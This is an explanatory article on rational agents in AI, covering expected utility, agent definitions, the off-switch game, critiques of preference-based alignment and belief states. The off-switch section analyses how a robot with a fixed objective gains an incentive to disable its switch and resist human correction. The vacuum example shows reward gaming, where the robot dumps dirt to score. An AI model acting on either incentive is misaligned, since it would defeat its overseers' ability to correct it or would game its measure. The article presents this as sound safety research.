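# Rational agents in artificial intelligence

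## From modelling thought to judging action

In artificial intelligence (AI), a rational agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to get the best result it can expect, by some stated measure. Chess programs, driverless cars and trading software all fit this description to some degree. The idea owes at least as much to economics and statistics as to psychology, and people who use it judge machines by whether their actions achieve goals, regardless of what goes on inside. Some early AI researchers instead wanted to explain human thinking, and wrote programs as theories of it. Others wanted machines that reasoned correctly, on the model of logic.

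### Agents, goals and utilities

An agent is anything that receives inputs from an environment and acts on it. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects how its actions turn out. For a driverless car, this includes the road and the other drivers. A percept is the input the agent receives at one moment, such as a camera frame or a typed message, and an action is anything the agent can do in response.

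A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about. Goals sort outcomes into two piles, reached and not reached, and for many decisions that is too coarse. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, so that costs, delays and near misses can count as well. Usually the agent cannot be sure which outcome will follow from an action. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey that urged AI researchers to learn some economics, sets out the usual remedy, which is to weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

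EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the largest sum.

Suppose a traveller can get to the station by bus or by taxi. The bus is cheaper but arrives too late for the train one time in five, while the taxi arrives too late one time in fifty. Suppose also that catching the train has a utility of 100 by bus and 90 by taxi, and missing it has a utility of 20 by bus and 10 by taxi. The bus then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, and the taxi 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 10 = 88.4, so the taxi is the better choice. If the bus were late only one time in ten, its expected utility would be 92 and it would be the better choice. The goal of catching the train is not enough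 to decide between them, because either vehicle could achieve it and neither guarantees it.

### Four definitions of AI

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, classifies definitions of AI in its opening chapter by whether they treat intelligence as a matter of thought or of behaviour, and whether they measure it against human performance or an ideal of doing the right thing. Each of the four combinations has had its own research programme.

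| | Human standard | Ideal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Thinking humanly: the General Problem Solver | Thinking rationally: logic-based AI |
| Behaviour | Acting humanly: the Turing test | Acting rationally: agent design |

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If something blocked the operation, removing the obstacle became a new goal. A traveller who reasoned like this would notice the distance to the station, think of a taxi, realise that calling one requires a phone, and look for a phone.

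Newell and Simon wanted their program to solve problems the way people do, not just to get the right answers. They gathered protocols, detailed records of people working on the same problems, and compared the order and timing of the program's steps with those of the human subjects. Where these differed, they changed the program and compared again. They hoped to extend this method to more and more tasks until they could identify the parts common to all of them as general intelligence. This is the purest form of the thinking humanly approach, because a program that solved every problem by steps no person takes would have failed.

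Alan Turing's 1950 test sets no requirements for how a machine reaches its answers. A human interrogator puts written questions to an unseen respondent, and a computer passes if the interrogator cannot tell whether the answers come from a person or a machine. To pass a rigorous version, a machine needs to handle language, store what it learns, draw conclusions and adapt to new circumstances, so the test outlined much of the field's agenda. But AI researchers have put little effort into passing it. Russell and Norvig explain why by comparing AI to flight, which engineers achieved once they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics.

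Logic-based AI still focused on thought, but judged it by the stricter standard of logic instead of by comparison with humans. It descends from Aristotle's syllogism, a pattern of argument that yields true conclusions whenever the premises are true. By 1965 programs existed that could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. That year Alan Robinson published resolution, a way of putting logic into a form suited to machines, and for a while many researchers thought they had a general method of automated reasoning. Within about five years they found that it was too weak to prove theorems that people find hard, or for practical work such as planning a robot's movements. Logic in its usual form also requires certain knowledge, which hardly anyone has about politics, war or public transport, and a faster reasoning program would not have removed that difficulty.

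In agent design, the remaining approach, the designer specifies an environment, the percepts and actions available, and a measure of success, then looks for a program that does well by that measure. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. This definition doesn't specify how the program chooses its actions.

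### From the knowledge level to the 1995 textbook

Allen Newell, one of the builders of the General Problem Solver, took an important step towards this view. From 1955 onward, he sought to understand the human mind through computer simulation, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (1997). Yet in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he offered a way to describe an intelligent system while ignoring how it thinks.

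The address starts from the familiar fact that engineers can describe the same machine as electrical circuits, as logic operating on bits, or as a program manipulating symbols. Each description stands on its own, so a programmer doesn't need to know electronics, but each also reduces to the one below. Newell proposed a further level above the program, the knowledge level, at which the system is an agent with only a body that can act, some knowledge and some goals. One law, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour. If the agent knows that an action will bring about one of its goals, it selects that action.

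On this account, knowledge is whatever an observer has to ascribe to the agent for the principle to yield the agent's behaviour. It does not correspond to any particular data structure in the machine. People reason about each other in the same way. Someone waiting in a restaurant expects a friend to turn up because the friend knows where the place is and promised to come, and they can expect this without a theory of the friend's brain. Newell thought this kind of reasoning was also useful in building AI systems, because a designer can work out what a system should do before choosing its mechanism.

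Newell acknowledged that the principle is a weak guide to choice. The traveller knows of no action that is certain to catch the train, so the principle alone selects nothing. If both vehicles were certain to arrive in time, an auxiliary rule would select both without choosing between them. Another rule favours actions that serve two goals at once, so in that case it would select the bus if the traveller also wanted to save money. Game theorists and decision theorists had added preferences and expected values, but Newell denied that such additions ever lead to a principle that determines the action in every case.

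The address illustrates the point with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a rival whom her lover would have to marry. She signals a door to him, and the story ends before the reader learns what was behind it. Newell argued that a full account of what the princess knows and wants would not reveal which door she chose. A theorist could always credit her with a complete set of preferences from which the choice follows. Newell held that this "abandons the enterprise", because the preferences then determine the choice directly and her knowledge of the world no longer explains it.

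Doyle drew the opposite conclusion, that a principle which doesn't compare goals, or ways of reaching them, is nearly useless to an agent that has to pick one. Doyle's 1992 survey named expected utility as the proper standard for the knowledge level. The two had partly different aims. Newell wanted a law for predicting agents from what they know, and such a law can be useful even if it sometimes gives no answer. Doyle wanted a norm for how an agent should think and act when thinking takes effort, and for that purpose the missing answers are a defect. Russell and Norvig's definition, which refers to the "best expected outcome", follows Doyle.

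The 1992 survey comes much closer to defining AI as the computational study of rational behaviour than Doyle's 1983 essay, *What is Rational Psychology?*, which often gets the credit. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) attributes that definition, which would in effect equate rational behaviour with intelligence, to Doyle's 1983 work. But the essay called for a branch of mathematics that would classify all possible minds, including vending machines, and stated that this "is not the study of rational agents". The shift towards rationality was still incomplete in 1988, when Doyle's *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* found it curious that AI gave rationality "little explicit role". Doyle's editorial of the same year, *Big Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that the notion ran through all of AI's neighbouring disciplines more than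 through AI itself.

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook adopted this idea in 1995, presenting search, logic, planning, probability and learning as parts for building agents. Earlier courses had tended to teach them as separate subjects. The same year, Russell and Subramanian wrote bluntly that an agent's actions are what matter first, and that it may turn out not to think at all. Planning and reasoning were still treated as ways to find the right action, but this view also made room for researchers such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that a machine could do the right thing without planning or reasoning.

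### Why action became the standard

One of Russell and Norvig's two reasons for preferring the rational-agent approach is its generality. Correct inference is only one way of acting well. A person who touches a hot stove pulls back by reflex, which usually works better than a slower movement taken after careful thought. Doyle gives the example of a soldier who dives to the ground at the whistle of a shell. An unnecessary dive does little harm, but stopping to work out whether the shell is a danger can be fatal. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion may also choose well without calculating anything.

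Sound reasoning is not sufficient either. Doyle sums up the guidance a reasoner gets from pure logic as "If it's sound, do it!", but worthless conclusions follow from one's beliefs just as validly as useful ones. The traveller could spend all morning deducing truths about the bus timetable and miss the train.

The stove example shows that acting well need not involve inference at the moment of action, but it does not show how much an agent can do by reflex alone. A reflex works only in circumstances that suit it. When a fixed rule happens to give the best choice, Doyle compares it to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day.

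The other reason is that rationality can be written down as a standard. Given the traveller's probabilities and utilities, anyone can check whether a program picks the taxi, and a designer can sometimes work backwards from the standard to a design that provably meets it. This is largely impossible when the aim is imitation, because human behaviour has no specification apart from the behaviour itself, and people differ. The mathematical standard also connects AI to other fields that use much the same standard. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise utility.

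This second reason needs more qualification than the first. No machine can always take the optimal action in a complex environment, because the computation takes too long, and Simon had been arguing since the 1950s for a "bounded" rationality suited to agents with limited time and knowledge. The standard is also only as good as the objective somebody supplies. Doyle pointed out that an artificial agent's preferences can differ from its designer's through error, by intent, or because the agent changes them with experience. Russell later went further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, arguing that it was a mistake to extend this definition of intelligence from humans to machines at all, because machines, unlike people, are not entitled to pursue their own objectives. This is a serious objection about what to build, but it does not revive the case for judging machines by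 how closely their thinking resembles ours, since a machine that thought exactly like a person could also have bad objectives.

### Whether this changes the subject

An older worry is that the shift replaced one inquiry with another. Jordan and Russell, in *Computational Intelligence*, distinguish two views of AI, as an engineering discipline that creates intelligent machines and as an empirical science that models human intelligence. Someone who came to the field for the science can argue that understanding a mind means knowing how it produces its behaviour. The rational-agent standard scores only the behaviour, which very different mechanisms can produce. For example, a long table of stored answers and a careful reasoner might both send the traveller to the taxi rank. On this view, a machine can meet the standard perfectly and teach us nothing about minds.

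Part of the reply is to accept the division as healthy. In *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence*, Doyle and Dean include among the field's aims the construction of intelligent machines "whether or not these operate in the same way as people do". Russell and Norvig recall that early authors often confused the two inquiries, arguing that an algorithm that did a task well must be a good model of human performance, or the reverse. In their view, both AI and cognitive science developed faster once researchers separated the claims. Simulation does not guarantee understanding in any case. Doyle asked in 1983, "what do simulations of speculations tell about anything except the speculations?" This criticism is unfair to Newell and Simon, who checked their program against human records, but it has some force against anyone who skips that step.

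The more ambitious part of the reply is that studying rational action is itself a way of studying minds. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, in the section *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the field's scientific goal as finding the principles that make intelligent behaviour possible "in natural or artificial systems", and treats thought as important for its effect on action. On this view, researchers should explain what a creature's thinking is for before explaining how it works. *Representation and Rationality*, Kirsh's 1983 Oxford thesis on the foundations of cognitive science, describes a two-step method, favoured by some researchers, that begins by interpreting the system under study as a rational being with knowledge and goals. The idea has lasted into more recent work, such as a 2015 article in *Science* by Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum, whose title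 presents computational rationality as a "converging paradigm" for brains, minds and machines. The article is included in *Bounded optimality*, a reading list on the website of Horvitz, a computer scientist.

The reply works better for some questions about minds than for others, and Newell had already described roughly where it fails. Knowledge and goals are enough to predict that people can find their own bedrooms, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures. They are a poor guide to whether a person will remember a telephone number just looked up, or what a person will make of a new set of mathematical axioms after a few minutes' study. Those predictions require the level below, which includes memory, search and shortcuts. Newell held that a full description of an intelligent system always requires both levels.

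## What an agent is and when its action is rational

The theory of agents has a more exact version of Newell's distinction between what a system does and the mechanism that does it. An agent function maps every possible history of percepts to an action. It is a purely mathematical object, so it has no speed or memory. An agent program is the code that produces the behaviour, and the architecture is the machine that runs this code and connects it to sensors and motors. Russell and Norvig (1995) sum up the physical side as "agent = architecture + program" in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook's first edition.

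### Function, program and architecture

Russell and Subramanian define the three terms in a way that takes account of time. At each tick of a clock, the architecture M takes the program l, the program's internal state and the latest percept. It runs a limited number of instructions, then returns a new internal state and an action. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the action may be null, meaning that the machine does nothing for the moment. Working through every possible sequence of percepts in this way gives the agent function that program l implements on machine M:

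f = Agent(l, M)

The agent function takes the whole history of percepts as input, but the agent program receives only one percept at a time, so it has to store any earlier percept that matters to a later choice.

Many programs can implement the same function. Russell and Norvig's example is the square-root key on a calculator. A table of stored answers and a procedure that repeatedly improves a guess display the same digits, and if they take equally long, nobody could tell them apart from outside. Conversely, one program can implement different functions on different machines. One exercise in the textbook's online problem set, AIMA Exercises' *Intelligent Agents*, is to decide whether doubling a machine's speed changes the agent function. By Russell and Subramanian's definition it usually does, because the function records what happens at each tick, and a chess program that moved after four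 ticks now moves after two.

There are also functions that no program can implement on a given machine, such as the one that always plays the best chess move within the time limit. A program could find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but on an ordinary computer it would run out of time and lose the game long before it finished searching. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish computable functions, whose output some program eventually produces, from the much smaller set of feasible ones, whose output some program produces on time on the machine in question. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recommends aiming for the best program the machine can run, a standard called bounded optimality.

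### What rationality depends on

To judge an agent, somebody has to supply a performance measure, an outside standard that scores the results of its behaviour. Russell and Subramanian represent it as a utility function U over whole histories of the environment. The value of an agent function f in an environment E is the utility of the history that it brings about:

V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, the agent's value is an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. The agent doesn't need to represent the performance measure. For example, people can score a calculator for accuracy even though it has no concept of accuracy.

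The performance measure applies to the environment, not to the agent's opinion of its own work. Otherwise an agent could become perfectly rational by deluding itself, like a person who fails to win a Nobel Prize and decides that it was never worth having. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, which gives this example, lists four things that determine what is rational at any given time: the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge of the environment, the actions it can perform, and its percepts so far. For every possible percept history, a rational agent selects an action that it can expect to maximise the measure, given those percepts and whatever knowledge its designer built in.

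A change in any of the four can reverse a choice. The traveller from the previous section had good reason to take a taxi to the station, but should take the bus if only the fare matters, if the bus turns out to be more punctual, if there are no taxis, or if there is a long queue at the taxi rank.

This definition does not require omniscience. Russell and Norvig describe a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. Crossing was still rational, because nothing he had perceived gave any warning. Radar that detected the door would have made him more successful but no more rational. An agent can also succeed without being rational, as when a traveller takes the unreliable bus on a whim and happens to catch the train. Judging an agent by its expected results is fairer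 to it. It is also more practical, Russell and Norvig argue, because no designer could build a machine that always does what turns out to be best.

A rational agent gathers information when it expects a better result from doing so than from acting without it. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking has no percept of the approaching truck, but this wilful ignorance doesn't make the crossing rational. The pedestrian could have looked first, and given what they already knew about busy roads, looking had a better expected result.

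### One vacuum cleaner, three measures

The textbook's standard example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right or suck. Its designer knows the layout, and knows that sucking always cleans the current square and that clean squares stay clean, but doesn't know where the dirt is. One possible agent function tells the robot to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

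Suppose the agent earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, counted after each action. If both squares are dirty and it starts in A, it sucks, moves right and sucks again, which earns 1, 1 and 2 points. It then moves back and forth between the two clean squares for the remaining 997 steps, earning 2 points each time, for a total of 1,998. No agent can do better from this start, since cleaning both squares takes at least three steps. Russell and Norvig count the agent as rational because its unnecessary movement loses no points.

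If an agent loses one point for every move, the same agent makes 998 moves and ends with 1,000 points. An agent that stopped moving after the second suck would make one move and end with 1,997. The shuttling agent is now irrational, although neither its behaviour nor its world has changed. The better agent also needs a different kind of program, one that remembers which squares it has seen clean, because a clean square A looks the same whether or not B is clean.

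The rational choice here also depends on prior knowledge. An agent that starts on a clean square doesn't know whether the other one is dirty. Going to check loses one point, and cleaning up any dirt there gains 999, so checking is worthwhile unless the chance of dirt is below about one in a thousand. If clean squares could become dirty again, a rational agent would also have to go back occasionally.

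A third measure, the amount of dirt collected, seems equally sensible but can reward an agent for dumping dirt and collecting it again. In the world described so far, the agent can collect only two loads. If the designer added an action that empties the dustbag onto the floor, an agent that alternately sucked and dumped on square A would collect 500 loads in 1,000 steps without ever visiting B. By the designer's measure, it would be far more rational than an agent that cleaned both squares and stopped. In the 1995 edition, the equivalent agent brings in a fresh load of dirt every morning.

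Russell and Norvig conclude that designers should score what they want in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. This is good advice, but designers still have to decide whether the difference matters between a steady, mediocre cleaner and an energetic one that takes long breaks, since both can keep the floor equally clean on average.

### Which systems count as agents

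The definition of an agent used so far is broad. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) applies it to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. A thermostat receives a temperature and switches a furnace on or off. A language model answering a single prompt also qualifies, with the prompt as its percept and the reply as its action. So does the same model running in a loop, where software passes its output to tools such as a search engine or a command line, returns the results, saves notes and repeats until the task is done.

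A definition that covers all of these cannot distinguish between them, and Russell and Norvig did not intend it to. They call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and say that treating a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" would hardly help anyone understand it. But people often want to know whether a system is pursuing a goal, particularly if it might pursue the wrong one, and this requires a narrower criterion.

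The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers one way to define an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the view that an agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully understand as trying to optimise an objective. One can describe a thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, but this is not especially useful, because a description of the switch is just as short and predicts as much. The goal is far more informative when a model running in a loop is repairing software. An observer who knows the goal can predict that the system will try a different repair if the first one fails, without knowing what either repair will be. A model answering one prompt falls somewhere in between, since its purpose may help to predict the reply but there is no later behaviour to predict.

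This criterion comes in degrees and partly depends on what the observer finds convenient. An object can also meet it by luck. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to do anything. They make the same objection to a formal version of the intentional stance by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if an objective allows a much shorter description of its behaviour. Both versions depend only on what the system actually does.

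Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it starts going left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do equally well before the swap, but it would keep turning right afterwards.

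An ordinary thermostat fails this test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room got cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, similarly. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts. In their view, simple agents often get most of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

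The test is harder to apply to language models. A model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, don't change while it answers a prompt, which suggests grouping it with the finished policies. But if the prompt includes the information that the switch marked "heat" now cools the room, the model can recommend a different switch. It is debatable whether this is a new policy or the same policy responding to a new input. The same doubt arises about people, because an agent function in Russell and Subramanian's sense already covers every history a person could experience. When a model runs in a loop, acting and receiving the results, it can discover a change without being told. If a tester swaps the effects of two commands, the model gets the wrong results and may switch to the other command. The test has a considerable advantage over asking whether a description is useful, because a tester can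 run this experiment and observe what happens.

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes agents, which generate a policy, from programs that only execute one. Under this definition, an agent has four parts: a goal, a generator that works out courses of action while the system runs, a memory that persists across interactions, and an interface to an environment. The definition excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the state of a group of computers with the desired state and applies corrections its developers specified in advance. A thermostat does the same for a room, so the definition should exclude it too. Foster also excludes a language model that keeps nothing between prompts, because it lacks persistent memory and pursues no goal across interactions. A system that keeps its context, adapts to feedback and chooses its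 own steps towards a user's goal qualifies as an agent.

| | Thermostat | Model answering one prompt | Model in a loop with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives inputs and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional stance | Adds little | Adds something | Adds a lot |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | Only together with its designers | Arguably, if the prompt reports the change | Yes, if it adjusts to changed effects |
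| Generates its policy (Foster) | No | No | Yes |

An obvious objection to Foster is that planning programs have generated courses of action for decades, including one that controlled a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Foster replies that engineers had to give those planners a complete model of the possible states and actions, while today's agents have to work out as they go which observations matter and what a tool will do, but accepts that this is a difference of degree. The distinction is useful to engineers, who can inspect a fixed policy before deployment but not one that doesn't exist yet. It is less useful for deciding what can act rationally. A chess program that searches within fixed rules would presumably not meet Foster's definition, though its moves are among the clearest examples of rational action by a machine.

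The broad definition is enough for judging whether an action is rational, since anyone can score any system that has inputs and outputs. The causal test is better for judging whether a system is steering towards a result or producing it by accident. None of these criteria establishes that a system is a moral agent, one that can deserve blame.

### The trouble with fixed objectives

In this account of rationality, someone outside the agent supplies the measure of success. Russell calls this the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. It works in a board game, where the rules define winning. But Russell argues that in the real world, people can hardly ever specify what they want completely and correctly. The machine pursues the objective as specified, including its mistakes and omissions. A more capable machine pursues it more effectively and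 may act to prevent interference, so a faulty objective becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable.

This argument does not require the machine to have consciousness or desires of its own. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt is harmless because its owner can see the mess and turn it off, but Russell worries about machines whose owners cannot do this. The first step is the best supported, since people face the same difficulty when they try to write a watertight contract. The third is a prediction about capable machines, and it depends on whether a machine would have a reason to resist correction.

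*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a very simple setting in which a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the value to the human, but it is unsure what that value is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the human knows which it is and always decides correctly. The robot's options then have these expected values:

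- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. The gain of 4 over acting at once equals the expected harm the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

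A robot with a fixed objective has no such reason to wait. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting is worth less than acting at once if the human might stop it by mistake. It then does better by disabling the switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. This supports the third step of Russell's argument, at least for machines that maximise expected utility and have the means to interfere.

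Uncertainty about the objective helps only if the robot can learn something from the human. An agent that can never learn more about its objective can replace all the possibilities with their average, in this case 2, and behave as if it were certain. The human's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good. A decision made by tossing a coin would give it none, and waiting would be worth only 1.

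Real people are somewhere between perfect judges and coin tossers. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the action is worth, waiting has the value

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. The threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, provided the possible gain and loss are the same size and the action is more likely good than bad. A robot that is 99% sure should therefore wait only for a human who errs less than one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

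They use a more forgiving model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action worth U is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, this human misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait, Δ, is

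Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and E[π′(U)] is the average of that rate over the robot's belief. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

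The formula also shows the main weakness of the proposal. As the robot learns more, σ² shrinks and so does its incentive to wait. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but a robot that is confident but wrong about what people want loses the incentive just when people need it to wait. Keeping the robot as unsure as possible does not solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game, the robot can learn only from the human's decision. With other sources of information, a robot might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

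*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which Nature first draws the value of the action and only the human learns it. In this form, the game clearly requires the human to know what an action is worth before anyone has taken it, which is a strong assumption.

### Whether preferences can stand in for values

The game also assumes that the action has a single value for the human to know. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the use of this assumption throughout AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably according to human values. The paper calls the dominant approach "preferentist" because it treats human values as preferences, and good machine behaviour as satisfying those preferences.

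One objection is that people's preferences have gaps. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. No pair of ordinary numbers can represent that. In the off-switch game, such a person might press the switch because the choice is too hard, and the robot would wrongly conclude that its proposed action had negative value.

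Preferences also leave out people's reasons. Suppose one traveller prefers the train to the plane because of the climate and another because of a fear of flying. They will probably disagree about a low-emission plane, but a machine that has recorded only their shared preference cannot predict which of them will board it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar argument, and adds that attempts to repair the approach have to use ideas from outside it. For example, some economists disregard choices that people make under the influence of addiction. This seems right, but nothing in a ranking of options marks addiction as a bad reason for choosing.

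People's preferences change. When they change because a person has learned something, a machine can try to satisfy the preferences the person would have with better information. Changes are harder to deal with when people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones. For a machine that aims to satisfy current preferences, altering them may also be easier than satisfying them. The off-switch game leaves out this possibility, because the robot can learn the value of the action but cannot change it.

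It is also hard for a machine to infer preferences from behaviour. The formula for human error in the off-switch game, like many others, treats mistakes as random noise around the best choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many mistakes are systematic, such as answering the same question differently when it is reworded. Without some assumption about how people go wrong, their behaviour even fits the absurd theory that they are trying to get what they least want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which rules out many such theories but still allows for mistakes. Asking people to compare options directly also has problems. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), many datasets that developers use for this consist largely of nonsensical conversations, in which people pick the less absurd of two unrealistic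 replies.

These objections have less force for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade one value against another when they buy groceries or plan a trip, so a single number can represent what they want reasonably well, as in the traveller's choice between a bus and a taxi. The objections matter most for a general assistant that works for someone over years and across every part of life. For such systems, they propose replacing preferences with standards that suit the system's social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate. These standards can rule out helping with a harmful request however strongly the user prefers it, whereas a machine that simply satisfies the user's preferences would have to help.

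But nobody can write down everything a good assistant should do, so Russell's first step applies to roles as well as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also grant that a machine's uncertainty about its objective may remove some of its dangerous incentives. A machine that is unsure what its role requires can still do better by waiting for someone who knows, if that person is reliable enough.

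## How an agent perceives its environment and learns from it

Most agents are unsure about the world they act in and must learn about it from their percepts. The difficulty depends on both the environment and the agent.

### What makes an environment hard

The vacuum cleaner's two-square world is easier than most real environments because the robot's only real difficulty is that it can't see the other square.

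An agent has a partial view when its sensors miss something that matters to its choice. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a driver who is not looking in the mirror. The driver's percepts are the same whether the next lane is empty or occupied, but changing lanes is safe only if the lane is empty. An agent like this has to remember what it saw earlier and work out what has probably happened since.

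When an environment involves chance, the same action in the same situation can have different results. An environment can also seem random to an agent that sees only part of it. For example, the order of a shuffled deck is fixed, but a poker player who can't see that order has to treat the next card as random.

Some environments change while the agent deliberates. For example, a taxi keeps moving while its driver thinks. Chess with a clock is an intermediate case, because the board stays the same while a player thinks but the player's remaining time decreases.

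Later editions of the textbook add to the 1995 list whether the environment contains other agents and whether its rules are known. Other agents matter because their actions depend partly on what they expect the first agent to do. This is most of what makes chess hard, since both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. Not knowing the rules is a separate problem from having a partial view. A poker player knows the rules but can't see the other players' cards, whereas someone trying a new video game may see everything on the screen without knowing what the buttons do.

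| Environment | Full view | Free of chance | Waits while the agent thinks | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with a clock | Yes | Yes | Board yes, clock no | Yes |
| Backgammon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driving a taxi | No | No | No | Yes |

It also matters whether an agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. A program that labels satellite images can treat each image separately, but a chess player's options depend on the moves already made.

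### Belief states

The standard model of an agent with a partial view is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it over from operations research and defined it by six components:

- S, the set of possible states of the environment
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
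- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action *a* in state *s*
- Ω, the set of possible percepts
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of percept *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward over time. Each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. This is equivalent to assuming that the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

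Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state. After taking action *a* and receiving percept *o*, it calculates a new belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum runs over every state *s* the agent might have been in and gives the probability of arriving in *s′*, without yet taking the percept into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the percept likely. The denominator is the overall probability of the percept, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

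A robot can learn a good deal about where it is without seeing anything distinctive. Suppose it is in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with its goal on square 3. The other squares all look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way, and if the robot runs into a wall, it stays where it is. At first it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east, but before it looks around, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It then looks and doesn't see the goal, which rules out square 3. Dividing the other three probabilities by their total of 0.667 gives 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. If the robot moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.74.

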